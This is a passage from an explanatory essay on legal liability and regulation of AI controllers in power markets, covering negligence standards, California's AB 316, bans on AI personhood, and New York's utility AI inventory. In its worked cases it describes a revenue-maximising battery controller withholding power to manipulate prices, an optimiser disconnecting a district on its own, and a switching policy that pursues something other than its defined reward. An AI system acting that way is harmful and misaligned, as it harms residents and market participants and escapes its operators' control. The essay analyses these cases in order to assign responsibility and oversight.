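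For the battery, a court would ask whether a careful company would have checked for withholding before letting a revenue-maximising controller make offers. A careful company probably would have, because withholding is a familiar way to make money in electricity markets. The answer does not depend on Ayres and Balkin's view of machine intentions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument might suggest that some agents have intentions, and Searle would maintain that the controller has none, but the company can owe the same care either way.

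The main objection is that manipulation is a form of cheating, and someone who distorts a price through carelessness has not cheated. A legislature could answer this objection by creating a separate, lesser offence. American courts could not easily do so, because the United States Code's *Prohibition of energy market manipulation* (2015) defines manipulation by reference to a securities statute, and the Supreme Court held in 1976 that negligence does not violate that statute. FERC would therefore probably need Congress to change the law.

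An objective standard could also make owners too cautious. Owners who feared an accusation whenever a battery held back power might sell too much at noon and have too little left for the evening. And nobody yet knows what reasonable care requires of a new kind of controller, so the first companies to reach court would learn the standard only after they had acted. Even so, an objective standard puts the burden on the party that can test the controller, limit its offers and switch it off. The tests of intent could still help a regulator decide how the controller produced the harm and how large a penalty the company deserves.

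### Laws about the machine's status

Some legislatures have directly addressed the claim that an AI system acted by itself. Under California's *AB 316*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that is alleged to have caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the law as narrow but targeted and says it took effect on 1 January 2026.

AB 316 is narrow because it removes one defence and creates no new liability. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the outage in the worked case happened in California, the grid company could not escape liability by saying that the optimiser had decided to disconnect the district. It could still argue that a supplier had changed the penalty without telling it. Residents would still have to prove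 negligence or some other ground for their claim.

Other states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also cover animals and features of the natural environment. These laws prevent a controller from owning property or being sued in its own name. They do not settle whether it has goals or intentions, since an animal can want food without being a legal person.

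One reason to deny personhood is that a company might use it to avoid paying damages. If the optimiser were a legal person with no money, residents could win a case against it and receive nothing. Companies can already attempt something similar by moving a risky business into a subsidiary with few assets. Supporters of personhood could reply that a law might require an AI system to hold insurance. But the company would then pay the premiums, and it is not obvious what residents would gain compared with suing the company itself.

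The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she points out that nonhuman legal persons, including Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, go back two thousand years, and that all of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, act without legal status, and sometimes no identifiable person holds the responsible position. Her argument suggests that a grid company should name a person to answer for each controller, and it can do so before the controller's legal status is decided.

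O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Law-Following AI*, describing expert-level AI agents as a new type of actor and arguing that companies should design them to obey human laws. A language-model agent in charge of the battery could, for instance, refuse to withhold power if withholding it would break the market's rules. But it would be hard to build an agent that obeys a ban on acting with a guilty state of mind, especially if people disagree about whether it has states of mind. Engineers would do better with a rule about conduct, such as a requirement to offer all available power unless the forecast shows a higher price later in the day.

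### New York's inventory

Regulators cannot apply any of these rules well without knowing which controllers companies use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water companies to describe every use of AI in their operations. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that they had 60 days, until 16 November, to reply, and that they must also disclose their AI policies and procedures. The commission plans to judge these against commonly accepted frameworks. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), companies will then have to report twice a year.

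The commission's reasons did not depend on whether AI systems have intentions. It listed "misconfiguration errors" among the risks, alongside hallucinations, bias, cyberattacks and systems that fail outside familiar conditions. Most of the uses it mentioned were modest, such as predicting outages and demand, and analysing drone images to find vegetation that needs cutting.

New York's broad definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have defined, whether or not the system protects anyone's safety. The optimiser in the worked case would therefore probably appear in New York's inventory, although it might escape the European duties. A trained switching policy should appear too, since people define its reward, even if it has learned to pursue something else.

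An inventory of uses could still omit the most important information, which is what each system can do on its own. "AI-assisted congestion management" might describe an agent that drafts proposals or one that can disconnect a district, and an engineer could turn the first into the second between reports. The commission would learn more if it also required each company to list the equipment each system can operate without approval, and to report any change to that list when it happens.
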